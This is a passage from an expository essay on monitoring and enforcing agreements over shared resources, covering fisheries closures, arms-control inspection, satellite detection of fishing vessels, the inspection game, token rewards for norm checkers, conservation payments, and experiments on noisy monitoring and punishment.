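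Proposals to limit AI development also combine rules that are easy to check with rules that are hard to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limiting the computation developers may use to train a system and banning some kinds of research. The computation limit would be verified by tracking specialised chips and checking what their owners use them for. Few manufacturers make these chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that are difficult to hide. Research leaves much less evidence, since a few people can work out a better training method on ordinary computers, and a forbidden experiment may look like a permitted one. For the research ban, the paper proposes a mixture of legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. If banned research continued, the computation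 limit would also restrain developers less, because better methods would let them build a more capable system with less computation.

### When effort moves to what nobody checks

People who can't profit from one breach may turn to something the agreement doesn't cover. The standard analysis, Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise, for example, may spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with weak rewards, or none, even for the tasks that are easy to measure.

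Full compliance with a fishing closure doesn't show how much the closure reduced the total catch. Suppose boats spend 50 days a season on the northern half of a lake and 50 on the southern half, and catch 50 tonnes in each. The users then agree to close the north, and everybody obeys. If the boats stay at home on the days they used to spend in the north, the total catch falls by half. If they go south instead, the crowded southern half might yield 70 tonnes, so the total falls by only 30%. The compliance record is perfect in both cases, but in the second the southern stock is worse off than before the agreement.

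Managers of the Alaskan halibut fishery shortened the season to hold down the catch, and fishers responded by adding boats and gear to catch more each day. By the early 1990s the season in the main areas lasted only two or three days a year, and crews fished through bad weather because they couldn't wait for better. In 1995 the fishery changed to individual quotas, which let owners spread their fishing over about eight months. The closed season had been easy to check, but it didn't stop crews from racing to catch fish. The quotas removed the reason to race but required more work to monitor landings.

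A successful closure also makes cheating more attractive, because fish become plentiful inside and scarce outside. Suppose the gain from one season of cheating in the closed ground rises from 1 to 3 while everything else stays the same. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.01, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement rises from 0.46 to 0.72. Users may therefore need to watch the ground more closely after it recovers than when they first closed it.

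These examples show why a high rate of compliance is poor evidence that an agreement works, though they don't show that users should prefer rules they can't check. Users who restrict one activity can separately monitor what they want to protect, for example by counting the fish in the whole lake, to see whether effort has moved somewhere harmful. They can also look for restrictions that are hard to get round. A boat that may not fish in the north can easily go south, but a tanker with separate ballast tanks has no other oily ballast to dispose of.

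### What a check gives away

Inspection can make the inspected party less secure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) gives this as the main reason that states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Both sides could save money by arming less, but each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure of compliance, and anything it sees may also help it win a war. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that the information that confirms compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets. If one side must see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would honour it.

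Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the two world wars, and in the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors looking for forbidden weapons asked to enter presidential compounds. A government with nothing forbidden in those buildings could still object, because a detailed plan of them would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. Refusing access is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it first appears.

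The model of the lake can show when closer inspection is worthwhile. Suppose there are no false alarms, and that tracking devices would raise the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.6. Each season, however, the devices also reveal good fishing spots to the other agent, which costs each agent c for as long as the agreement lasts. The agreement is then worth 2 − c a season instead of 2, and the condition for compliance becomes

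**δ ≥ 1/(1 + p(2 − c)).**

Without the devices, δ must be at least 0.83. If the loss from exposure, c, is 1, the devices lower this minimum to 0.63. If c is 1.8, they raise it to 0.89, making the agreement harder to keep. The devices leave the minimum unchanged when c is about 1.67, so a sixfold rise in detection helps deterrence unless it destroys more than five-sixths of the agreement's value. Even when c is lower, agents patient enough to keep the agreement without the devices would earn more without them.

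Fishers who reveal a good spot lose some fish, but a state that reveals where it keeps its missiles may lose far more than it saves by having fewer of them, so c can easily exceed the whole value of the agreement. The loss continues after the agreement ends because nobody can take the information back. The formula omits this later loss, so it makes inspection look better than it is for secrets that stay valuable.

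Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, which makes the conflict worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the problem that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. An observer can tell a battleship from a cargo ship at a distance, but when the two uses look alike from outside, an inspector has to go in to see what the owner is doing, and will see commercial secrets too.

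A device on a fishing boat could report only whether the boat entered an area closed to fishing, rather than publishing its whole track. Other users could then check compliance without learning the skipper's favourite spots, but they would have to trust the device and whoever built it.

### Satellites and software

Satellites have made activity at sea easier to monitor, though they help some agreements much more than others. Many large vessels carry an Automatic Identification System transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course to help avoid collisions. Satellites can pick up these signals far from land, but many fishing boats don't carry a transponder, and a crew that wants to avoid detection can switch theirs off.

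Radar satellites can detect a vessel's hull at night and through cloud without the crew's cooperation. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking records, using software trained to find vessels and estimate which were fishing. They found that between 72% and 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. These vessels were not necessarily breaking a rule, because some countries don't require public broadcasts and some track their own fleets privately.

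Two studies from 2025 applied similar methods to marine protected areas. Raphael Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in 47% of the coastal areas they examined, and about two-thirds of the vessels they detected were not publicly tracked. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found little or no industrial fishing in areas that fully or highly restrict it, with about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometer as in unprotected coastal waters. The findings are compatible because Seguin's team included the many protected areas that allow some industrial fishing, whereas Raynor's team studied areas that ban it. The low numbers in the strict areas would fit with a clear ban being easier to enforce, but they don't prove it, because governments may also have chosen places where few people wanted to fish.

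Intermittent satellite checks can still catch boats that repeatedly enter a closed ground. Suppose a radar satellite passes over the ground once every six nights and detects every boat there. A boat that enters on one random night has a one in six chance of being detected. If it enters on five random nights in a season, the chance of being detected at least once is about 60%, the figure in the example at the start. But a skipper who knows the timetable can avoid detection by staying away on the nights the satellite passes.

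Satellite radar can detect a boat but usually can't identify it, and it can miss small boats altogether. It also can't measure how many fish are in the hold. Satellites have therefore helped a good deal in checking compliance with rules about where and when people fish, but little with rules about how much they catch.

For quotas, the comparable change is cameras on deck, with software that picks out the moments when the crew handles fish. A person would need weeks to watch a season's footage, so the software may make checking practical where it was too tedious before. It can also report a breach without showing anyone the rest of the recording, which eases the conflict between transparency and secrecy. But it can't detect whether the crew covered the lens or sorted fish out of view. If an agreement is vague, such as a promise to fish "responsibly", the software's result would depend on how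 someone interpreted the promise, and the parties could disagree about that even if they had both watched all the footage.

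## Who does the watching, and who pays for it

A fisher who spends a night watching the closed ground loses a night's fishing or sleep. If the watch keeps a poacher away, everyone who uses the lake benefits, including those who didn't help. Monitoring is therefore a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it. Each user would rather leave the work to the others, so a group that has agreed to limit its fishing can face the same free-rider problem again over monitoring. When watching is voluntary and requires giving up time or sleep, the detection probability, p, depends on whether anybody thinks it worthwhile to watch.

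### The inspection game

Game theorists study this decision with the inspection game. A fisher decides whether to cheat and, at the same time, a watcher decides whether to check. A fisher who cheats gains g if the watcher doesn't check and loses L if the watcher does. Here L is a loss, no longer a number of seasons. The watcher loses c by checking, and a check always reveals cheating. The watcher gains b by catching a cheater rather than missing one, perhaps because this saves fish that the watcher can catch later.

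| | Watcher checks | Watcher stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Fisher complies** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| **Fisher cheats** | −L, b − c | g, 0 |

The fisher's payoff comes first, and the watcher's includes only what the watcher's own decision changes.

Neither the watcher nor the fisher can settle on a fixed choice. The fisher would comply if the watcher always checked, so the checks would be wasted, but would cheat if the watcher never checked, so checking would become worthwhile. In equilibrium, both choose unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between their two options.

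Say the watcher checks with probability q. Cheating then brings the fisher (1 − q)g − qL on average, and complying brings 0. The two are equal when

**q = g/(g + L).**

If the fisher cheats with probability x, a check brings the watcher xb − c and staying at home brings 0. These are equal when

**x = c/b.**

With g = 1, L = 4, c = 0.1 and b = 5, the watcher checks in 20% of seasons and the fisher cheats in 2%.

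The 2% figure is for a watcher who gets the whole benefit of a catch. Suppose instead that ten neighbours share the benefit of 5 equally and only one of them ever checks. A catch is then worth 0.5 to the watcher, and cheating rises to 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Each check now has a 20% chance of catching someone, so it is worth 1 to the group on average and costs the watcher 0.1. But the watcher's share of that gain is also 0.1, which only covers the cost, so the watcher has no reason to check more often.

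Letting all ten neighbours check makes cheating slightly more common. Each neighbour hopes somebody else will go, and anyone who goes may find another neighbour already there. The chance that at least one person checks is still 20%, so each neighbour checks about 2.2% of the time. Cheating has to rise to about 24% before any of them is willing to check even that often.

### When a harsher penalty changes nothing

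If the users raise the penalty L from 4 to 9, the fisher still cheats in 2% of seasons, but the watcher checks in 10% of seasons instead of 20%, which halves the users' cost for checks. If cheating fell below 2%, checks would no longer be worth their cost, so the watcher would stop checking and cheating would become attractive again. The cheating rate depends on the watcher's costs and benefits, which the penalty doesn't change because the watcher doesn't receive it.

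On the lake, a larger penalty could make up for weaker monitoring because the probability of detection, p, did not depend on the penalty. Becker's argument assumes an authority that decides how often to check and then does so, whereas in the inspection game the watchers decide again each season whether to check.

A harsher penalty reduces cheating if the watcher keeps the fine, because the watcher then gains more from each catch. If the fine is the watcher's only reward, the cheating rate is c/L, where c is the cost of watching and L is the fine. With c at 0.1, raising L from 4 to 9 lowers the rate from 2.5% to 1.1%.

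A penalty also works if the watcher can commit in advance to a rate of checking. Checking in slightly more than 20% of seasons would stop all cheating at L = 4, and slightly more than 10% would be enough at L = 9. But once everybody complies, a watcher who has to pay for the checks will want to skip them.

Accidental detection can also deter cheating. Suppose passing boats spot 15% of breaches at no cost to anyone. At L = 4, it takes a 20% risk of detection to deter the fisher, so it still gains by cheating if nobody else checks. At L = 9, a 10% risk is enough, so the passing boats prevent cheating without any organised checks. Farmers who take turns with irrigation water rely on this kind of free observation.

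Harsh penalties can even increase cheating. If a watcher would feel bad about ruining a neighbour, a higher penalty lowers b, the watcher's gain from a catch, and so raises the cheating rate, c/b.

### Tokens for finding a breach

The ten neighbours could pay their watcher a bounty of 4.5 for each catch, which would bring the watcher's gain back to 5 and the cheating rate back to 2%. Catches would be so rare that the bounty would cost about 0.02 a season on average. But after a catch, each neighbour would rather the others paid it.

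In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) design a way to pay watchers without relying on donations or fines. Fines may be impossible to collect in the computer system they consider, because agents can leave and rejoin under a new name. In their example, agents post content on a website that forbids copyrighted images, among other things, and somebody has to check the posts before they appear.

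Each post costs its author one token. An agent can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts, but it gets paid only if it finds a violation. The reward is 1 divided by the proportion of posts that break the rules, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post. If one post in five breaks the rules, for example, finding a violation pays five tokens.

An agent volunteers to check whenever it holds fewer than a threshold number of tokens, and one volunteer is chosen at random. The supply of tokens has to stay steady, because nearly everyone can afford to post and nobody volunteers to check when there are too many, and agents often can't pay to post when there are too few. The poster's token therefore goes to another agent chosen at random, and when a checker finds a violation, a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent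 that has spent all its tokens gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

If violations are accidents, this arrangement can catch all of them. Careless agents make mistakes at the same rate however closely others check, so checking remains worthwhile. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, none can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently.

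No equilibrium can exist in which checkers catch every deliberate violation. If they did, nobody would attempt one, because a permitted post would bring more. Volunteers would then have nothing to find, so they would skip the work and simply claim to have checked. Violations would go unnoticed and become worthwhile again.

The designer can still make deliberate violations as rare as it likes. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 to its author, and a forbidden post is worth κ > 1 if it gets through and 0 if a checker stops it. After each post comes in, the system requests a checker with probability 1 − 1/κ, which makes authors indifferent between the two kinds of post. This probability is the inspection game's g/(g + L), where g = κ − 1 is what a violator gains if the post gets through and L = 1 is what the violator loses if it is stopped, both relative to a permitted post.

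The designer now chooses a tolerable rate of violations and sets the reward to match. For a rate of 1%, a checker earns 100 tokens for each violation found. To hold the rate there, the system follows an announced rule of checking more often if violations become more common and less often if they become rarer. With κ = 2, it normally checks half of all posts. If the violation rate rises to 2%, it checks three-quarters of them, and if the rate falls to 0.5%, it checks none. The system has to keep violations from becoming too rare, because checkers would then earn too little to continue.

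Two agents might try to exploit the rewards by having one post something forbidden for the other to find. Choosing both the checker and the payer at random removes the profit, because the pair is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled within about five rounds per agent, even from an extreme starting point. The simulations show that tokens keep circulating when agents follow the threshold rule. But the agents were programmed to follow it, so the simulations don't test whether agents would check if they were free to choose.

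Checking every post isn't always worthwhile. Suppose one post in five is an accidental violation and a check costs a tenth of a post's value to its author. Full checking then benefits the system as a whole only if each violation does harm greater than 1.5 times that value.

The mechanism would be hard to transfer to a lake. It assumes that a checker who finds a violation can prove it to everyone with almost no effort or expense. That is realistic for a copyrighted image, but not for a boat somebody saw in the dark. The tokens also have to buy something. If they bought days on the water, the fishers would need a way to keep out boats without tokens.

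### Guards who answer to the users

Perfect enforcement is impossible in the token system because a watcher earns nothing unless somebody cheats. If the users can see whether a watcher has gone out, they can pay for the patrol itself, which gives the watcher a reason to continue even if nobody cheats. In the example with a penalty of 4, they could make cheating unprofitable by hiring a guard to check in 21% of seasons. At 0.1 a check, the guard would cost the group about 0.02 a season.

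The users then have to make sure the guard is honest. A caught cheater would pay a bribe of up to 5 for the guard's silence, which is the penalty of 4 plus the gain of 1 from cheating. A guard on a fixed wage gains nothing by refusing it. Raising the penalty also raises the bribe a cheater would pay.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* lists accountable monitors among the features of long-lasting commons. These monitors are either users themselves or guards who answer to the users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a local official enforced the limit on how many cows each household could send to the shared pasture and kept half of any fine. In some Japanese villages, guards known as detectives patrolled the common land in pairs on horseback and could demand cash and sake from people they caught.

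Both arrangements pay the guard partly for catching offenders, so a larger fine makes the guard more eager to look. They also tempt the guard to invent offences. Users who know the land and their neighbours may notice this, and they can replace a guard they no longer trust. Ostrom drew the pattern from case studies, which show that using accountable guards can work for centuries, but not how much the guards contributed compared with everything else those villages did well.

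### Paying for protection, and for the inspector

Sometimes the watcher comes from outside and pays the people it watches. Under a conservation agreement, an environmental organisation pays a community to leave a forest or a nesting beach alone. Neither side can count on a court to enforce the deal, and they can renegotiate at any time. Gjertsen, Groves and colleagues (2021), in *Conservation Agreements*, model this as a repeated game. In each period the community either protects the resource or exploits it for a gain of e. The organisation can pay c to monitor. Monitoring detects exploitation with probability λ and never raises a false alarm. The community can see afterwards whether the organisation monitored.

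Paying the community in advance doesn't motivate it to protect the forest, because it already has the money when it decides what to do. It must expect later payments to depend on its conduct. The organisation also needs a reason to monitor, since it would rather save the money. In the model's best arrangement, the community always protects the forest and the organisation monitors at random. If the organisation didn't monitor, it pays the full amount next time. If it monitored and found nothing wrong, it deducts the cost of monitoring, and if it found exploitation, it pays even less. The organisation therefore loses nothing by monitoring, even though it never catches anyone. This avoids the contradiction in the token system, but only because the community can see that the monitoring took place.

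A 2017 draft of the same paper, Gjertsen, Groves and colleagues (2017), gives a formula for how often the organisation has to monitor when both sides have the same discount factor δ:

**μ = e/(λ(δd − c)).**

Here μ is the probability of monitoring, and d is the difference between the best and worst futures the agreement can offer the community. When d is larger, the community has more to lose, so fewer checks are enough.

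The size of d depends on how the two sides bargain. Suppose exploitation is worth 1 to the community and protection is worth 5 to the organisation. Monitoring costs 0.5 and catches four breaches in five, and δ is 0.9. If the community can secure half of the gains whenever the two renegotiate, the organisation has to monitor in about 10% of periods, compared with 24% if the community can secure only a quarter. If it can secure only a tenth, the agreement fails, because the community expects too little from future payments for the threat of losing them to deter exploitation. An organisation that bargains for a larger share may therefore spend what it saves on more monitoring, or lose the agreement.

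Gjertsen and colleagues compare the model with real agreements. In 2006, Conservation International agreed with Chumnoab Commune in Cambodia to protect 6,555 hectares of forest for about $8,760 a year. Around $3,600 of this paid for patrols by community rangers, with police support. Most of the rest bought eight water buffalo for villagers. The rangers and the national Forestry Administration, an independent party, checked compliance.

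Villagers cleared about 12 hectares in the first year. Under the contract, the commune would lose buffalo and, if three or more families were involved, half of the next year's benefits. The two sides negotiated a milder penalty. The commune had to name those responsible and protect another 12 hectares, and its next payment fell from four buffalo to two. The families could farm the cleared land for one season. The commune complied for the next two years, until land reform overtook the agreement in 2009.

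In Laos, conservation groups promised three villages an annual payment, at first $300 each, if the local population of endangered Eld's deer increased. The deer were too few to count reliably, so the groups looked for signs that the animals were using more of the habitat. After the first year, the groups found no change and paid anyway. After the second, they found fewer deer and rice paddies spreading into the habitat, and paid again, partly because they were reluctant to withhold money for school expenses. They abandoned the agreement soon afterwards. Better monitoring alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because the groups had already seen evidence of a breach and chose not to act on it. As Gjertsen and colleagues acknowledge, a few cases don't test the model.

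### Six trials of paid monitors

Communities that choose to monitor may differ from others in ways that also protect their forests or wells. To separate the effect of monitoring from these differences, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, ran coordinated randomised trials in six countries. They assigned 400 communities at random to receive a monitoring programme and collected data in another 347 that did not. Purohit's policy brief of the same title sets out the design:

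| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 / 40 |
| China | Surface water | Individual and industrial pollution | 80 / 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 / 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 / 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 / 50 |

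In each country, the researchers' partners trained local monitors and paid them to report monthly or quarterly for at least a year. The programmes shared the results with residents through flyers or meetings. The researchers then compared physical measures, such as deforestation, pollutants in the water or the electricity that wells used, and surveyed residents.

Slough and colleagues combined the six trials and found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge. They call these effects modest. According to Purohit, the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, which covers norms against damaging the resource and willingness to help protect it. It rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, a difference the researchers attribute to existing institutions.

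In five of the countries, at least 80% of the communities assigned to monitoring carried it out in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the partner organisations had a weaker local presence and the measuring instruments didn't work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, a study of the 80 communities there, also found that monitoring was less likely where leaders or residents had trouble coordinating.

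Random assignment makes these trials much stronger evidence of cause and effect than case studies. But they tested several measures at once. Monitors reported on the resource, and in most countries residents also attended workshops, so people may have used less because they learned how little was left rather than because they feared being caught. Some may also have moved to an unmonitored forest or well. And the programmes paid the monitors, which removed the obstacle that makes monitoring scarce in the inspection game. The results suggest that monitoring helps when somebody funds it, but they don't show that communities would keep funding it themselves.

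Better organisation doesn't always help the resource. *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia*, by Coppock, Karlan and colleagues, used random assignment to evaluate a four-year programme for communities that share grazing land. The programme improved how the communities governed the land, but not environmental or economic outcomes.

### People who patrol without pay

Some people take on the burden of monitoring a shared resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest. They ran an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who cooperate as long as they believe enough others do. The experiment was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to give to a common pool. The researchers also surveyed group members about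 monitoring and measured the condition of the forests.

Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Rustagi and colleagues conclude that costly monitoring is a key way conditional cooperators enforce cooperation.

The inspection game can include conditional cooperators who value knowing that others are doing their part, as well as their share of the saved fish. If this personal value adds 2 to the 0.5 that one of the ten neighbours gains from catching a cheater, cheating falls from 20% to 4%.

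The Ethiopian evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned conditional cooperators to groups at random. A group with a healthier forest has more to protect, so it may patrol more, and members who have seen cooperation succeed may be more willing to cooperate in an experiment. A later study of commons groups, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, adjusts statistically for pre-existing differences and for how groups formed. It found the best forest outcomes in groups that had both formal rules on use and cooperative values, and no comparable success in groups with only one of the two.

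## What people do when they cannot see each other's harvest

If many users are conditional cooperators, their behavior should depend on what they can see of one another. Field studies can hardly isolate this effect, because groups whose members see little of each other usually also share a larger forest or lake. In a laboratory, researchers can hide users from one another and keep everything else the same.

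### A shared harvest on a computer screen

Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, had groups of five students collect tokens from a shared grid of 29 by 29 cells. At the start, a quarter of the cells held a token, and students earned two cents for each token they collected. An empty cell had a 1% chance per second of growing a new token if all eight neighbouring cells held tokens, proportionally less if fewer did, and zero if none did. A group that cleared the grid therefore had nothing left to collect for the rest of the four-minute period. With the best possible timing, a group could collect about 665 tokens.

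Nine groups saw the whole grid, including the other players and a running count of what each had taken. In another 13 groups, each player saw only the cells within six cells of their own position. Every group played six periods, and the players could exchange text messages for four minutes before each of the first three or each of the last three.

In the first period, groups with the limited view collected more tokens than groups with the full view. The evidence is weak, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the view made no difference. Janssen attributes the gap to conditional cooperation, in which people who expect others to hold back do the same until they notice somebody harvesting fast. With a full view, they notice sooner.

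One visible cheat can lead a whole group to harvest more. Suppose one of five people always takes 10 tokens a minute, while the other four start at 4 and then match the average of the others they can see. If they can see everyone, they move up to 5.5, then 6.6, then 7.5, and eventually all five take 10. If nobody can see the fast harvester, the four stay at 4 and the group takes 26 tokens a minute instead of 50. The resource lasts longer, but the cheat gets a larger share of it. Janssen expected this side effect but did not measure it, and did not separately test which participants were conditional cooperators.

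The advantage of seeing less did not last. Over later periods, the groups' harvests changed as follows:

| Average change in a group's harvest from one period to the next | Full view | Limited view |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | +52 tokens | +20 tokens |
| Without messages | −6 (could be chance) | −30 tokens |

The players agreed on much the same rules whether or not their view was limited: leave isolated tokens alone, split the grid into four corners and a middle, and grab everything in the last 30 seconds. They followed these rules less well when their view was limited. Janssen found that players more often took tokens with few neighbours, which their rules usually protected, when no other player was close enough to see them. The difference was clearest in the periods with messages, when players had made an agreement.

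A few groups made up for not seeing each other's harvest by gathering in the middle of the screen at the start of a period, where each player could see that the others were waiting for the tokens to grow.

Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, added 22 groups that could send messages only during the harvest, so players had to stop collecting to type. Players with the limited view could message only those within six cells. The number of messages fell from around 50 per group per period to around 9, but communication still helped. Among groups that saw the whole grid and began in silence, the average harvest rose from 345 tokens to 433 once they could send messages this way. It rose from 271 to 480 when messaging did not interrupt collecting.

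In the combined data, restricting communication did more harm than limiting the view, which had no significant effect by itself. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a full view may matter mainly for keeping an agreement that people have already discussed. After the free messages stopped, groups with a full view still collected about 129 tokens more per period than groups that had never talked. Groups with a limited view collected only 25 more, a difference that could be due to chance. However, this contrast compares four groups with seven, all from the first experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

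When people see less of each other's harvests, they know less about what others do and are less observed themselves. There is much more evidence on the effect of being observed. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously or cooperatively. If half of all people cooperate, that corresponds to about 57% of those who are observed and 43% of those who are not. The effect was stronger in laboratories than in the field or online, and stronger in social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict, than in bargaining games. This average doesn't measure how seeing someone else take too much may discourage conditional cooperators.

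### Cooperation with a noisy signal

The theory of the shared fish count makes more precise predictions, which Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) tested on 240 students in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*. In most versions, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 10% chance of ending after each round (a discount factor of 0.9). Both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. This number tended to be higher when they cooperated but also varied at random. They learned their earnings only after the game ended, so they could not use them to infer their partner's choices during play.

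Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the noise in the signal and calculated the most two players could earn in each version if both always responded to the signal in the same way. On the scale below, a pair earns 0 if both always cheat and 1 if both always cooperate.

| What the players saw | Theoretical maximum | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's choice, without noise | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A signal with low noise | 0.95 | 0.77 |
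| A signal with medium noise | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| A signal with high noise | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| The partner's choice, but a new partner each round | 0 | 0.42 |

People cooperated less when the signal was noisier, as the theory predicts, but the levels of cooperation fit the theory less well. When the signal was good, people cooperated less than the theoretical maximum. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only an upper limit. But with medium or high noise they exceeded that limit, so some of them cooperated even though they would have gained more by cheating. With high noise, people cooperated about as much as they did when they changed partners every round.

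As people gained experience, their play moved closer to what the theory predicts. Over successive games, earnings rose in the three versions where cooperation is theoretically possible and fell in the three where it isn't. By the last game, 85% of players began by cooperating in the versions where cooperation is possible, compared with 41% in the others. However, earnings had nearly settled by the third game, so a longer session might not have closed the remaining gap between people's play and the theory.

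Hardly anyone seems to have used the threat of permanent collapse. At all but one noise level, the rule that best described players' choices was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and cheat if it was below.

Private signals should make cooperation much harder still. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) compared three versions of one game. All three had the same expected payoffs and, again, a 10% chance of ending after each round. In the first, players saw exactly what their partner did. In the second, each player's choice produced a signal that was right nine times in ten, and both players saw both signals. In the third, players saw only the signal about their partner. In the terms used for the lake, the detection probability p was 0.9 and the false-alarm probability f was 0.1. Each of the 206 students played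 only one version.

| | Exact view | Shared noisy signals | Private noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Kept cooperating after a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share who always cheated | 31% | 19% | 27% |

The first two rows cover the last four games of each session. Players with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw everything. Both partners made the same choice in 66% of rounds, compared with 72% under the exact view. Independent choices would have matched much less often.

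Private alarms pose a problem in theory because an agent who is sure its partner complied will blame every alarm on chance. These players had no reason to be sure, since 39% of them cheated in the first round when signals were private. A bad signal after that round was correct about 85% of the time, so it made sense to respond. In a mixed population, a minority of committed cheats can make alarms informative without anyone having to cheat at random, which may explain part of the result.

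Many players with private signals also seem to have kept a tally. In the best-fitting mixture of strategies, about a fifth of them added one for each good signal and subtracted one for each bad signal, keeping the total between −2 and 2, and cooperated unless it was negative. A player with a total of 2 would therefore still cooperate after one bad signal. In the version published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes of strategy reduce how much noise lowers the players' earnings.

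The behaviour contradicts the theoretical remedy in which each player keeps the partner indifferent between complying and cheating. In the simplest form of that remedy, players should react least to a signal when it is perfectly accurate, but people reacted most to it then. The gap between how often they cooperate after a good signal and after a bad one should be 29 percentage points with an exact view and 37 with noisy signals. The observed gaps were 35 points with an exact view, 25 with shared signals and 30 with private ones.

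These findings concern pairs who stay together for a whole game. Aoyagi and colleagues recount an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 met a new partner every round. In theory, the threat that cheating would spread through the group could have sustained cooperation, but it didn't.

Quick reactions also seem to lose their value when information is poor. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had participants play firms that saw only a noisy market price, and varied how long the firms had to wait before changing output. Responding sooner normally helps firms collude, because a firm that cheats profits for less time. With the noisy price, that benefit disappeared, which fits the theoretical warning about punishing based on too few signals.

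### Punishing on weak evidence

Players in those games could respond to a suspected cheat only by cheating too. In other experiments, mostly public goods games, people could pay to reduce a particular person's earnings.

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports an experiment in which 192 people played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 units and chose how many to put in a common pool, which paid every member 0.4 for each unit. Members then saw a figure for what each of the others had given. Depending on the version, this figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. When it was wrong, it was a different number from 0 to 20, picked at random. Each member received a separate figure, so two people could see different figures for the same person's contribution. In most versions, members could then pay to punish each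 other, and each unit spent cost the target three.

At 50% accuracy, if someone gives all 20 units, each other member has a 25% chance of seeing a contribution below 10. With three members looking, the chance that at least one of them sees such a low figure is 58%, compared with 14% at 90% accuracy. People punished more often when the information was less accurate, though each punishment was milder. Free riders therefore received too little punishment to change much, while many generous members were punished by mistake. With 90% accuracy, groups ended up about as well off as groups that couldn't punish at all, and with 50% accuracy they were worse off, even though punishing was optional.

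Perhaps stronger penalties would have worked better. Ambrus and Greiner tested this in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2011, published in a journal in 2012), with 339 students in groups of three over 50 rounds. Each round, a member either contributed 20 tokens or kept them, and each contribution gave every member 10 tokens, including the giver. In half the versions, the public record wrongly showed one contribution in ten as no contribution, but never the reverse. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target in the ordinary version and six in the strong version.

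| | Average gift, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Average gift, noisy records | Net earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.80 | 4.0 | 22.02 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 23.66 | 9.6 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.45 | 16.0 | 23.48 |

Each increase in the severity of punishment raised earnings when records were accurate, but when records were noisy, ordinary punishment lowered earnings and strong punishment left them roughly where they would have been with no punishment. With noisy records and ordinary punishment, members' gifts would have earned them 24.8 a round, but punishment reduced that by 5.7. With strong punishment, they would have earned 28.0, and punishment reduced that by 4.5.

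A member who kept the tokens gained 10 in that round. When a noisy record showed no gift, the other two members took away about 7 on average with ordinary punishment and about 10 with strong punishment, so only strong punishment came close to cancelling the gain. Even when all three members of a group give, the record falsely shows at least one as a free rider in 27% of rounds. Punished free riders tended to give in the next round, but punished givers became less likely to give. Givers whose record had been wrong reacted less strongly than other punished givers, perhaps because they could see why they had been punished.

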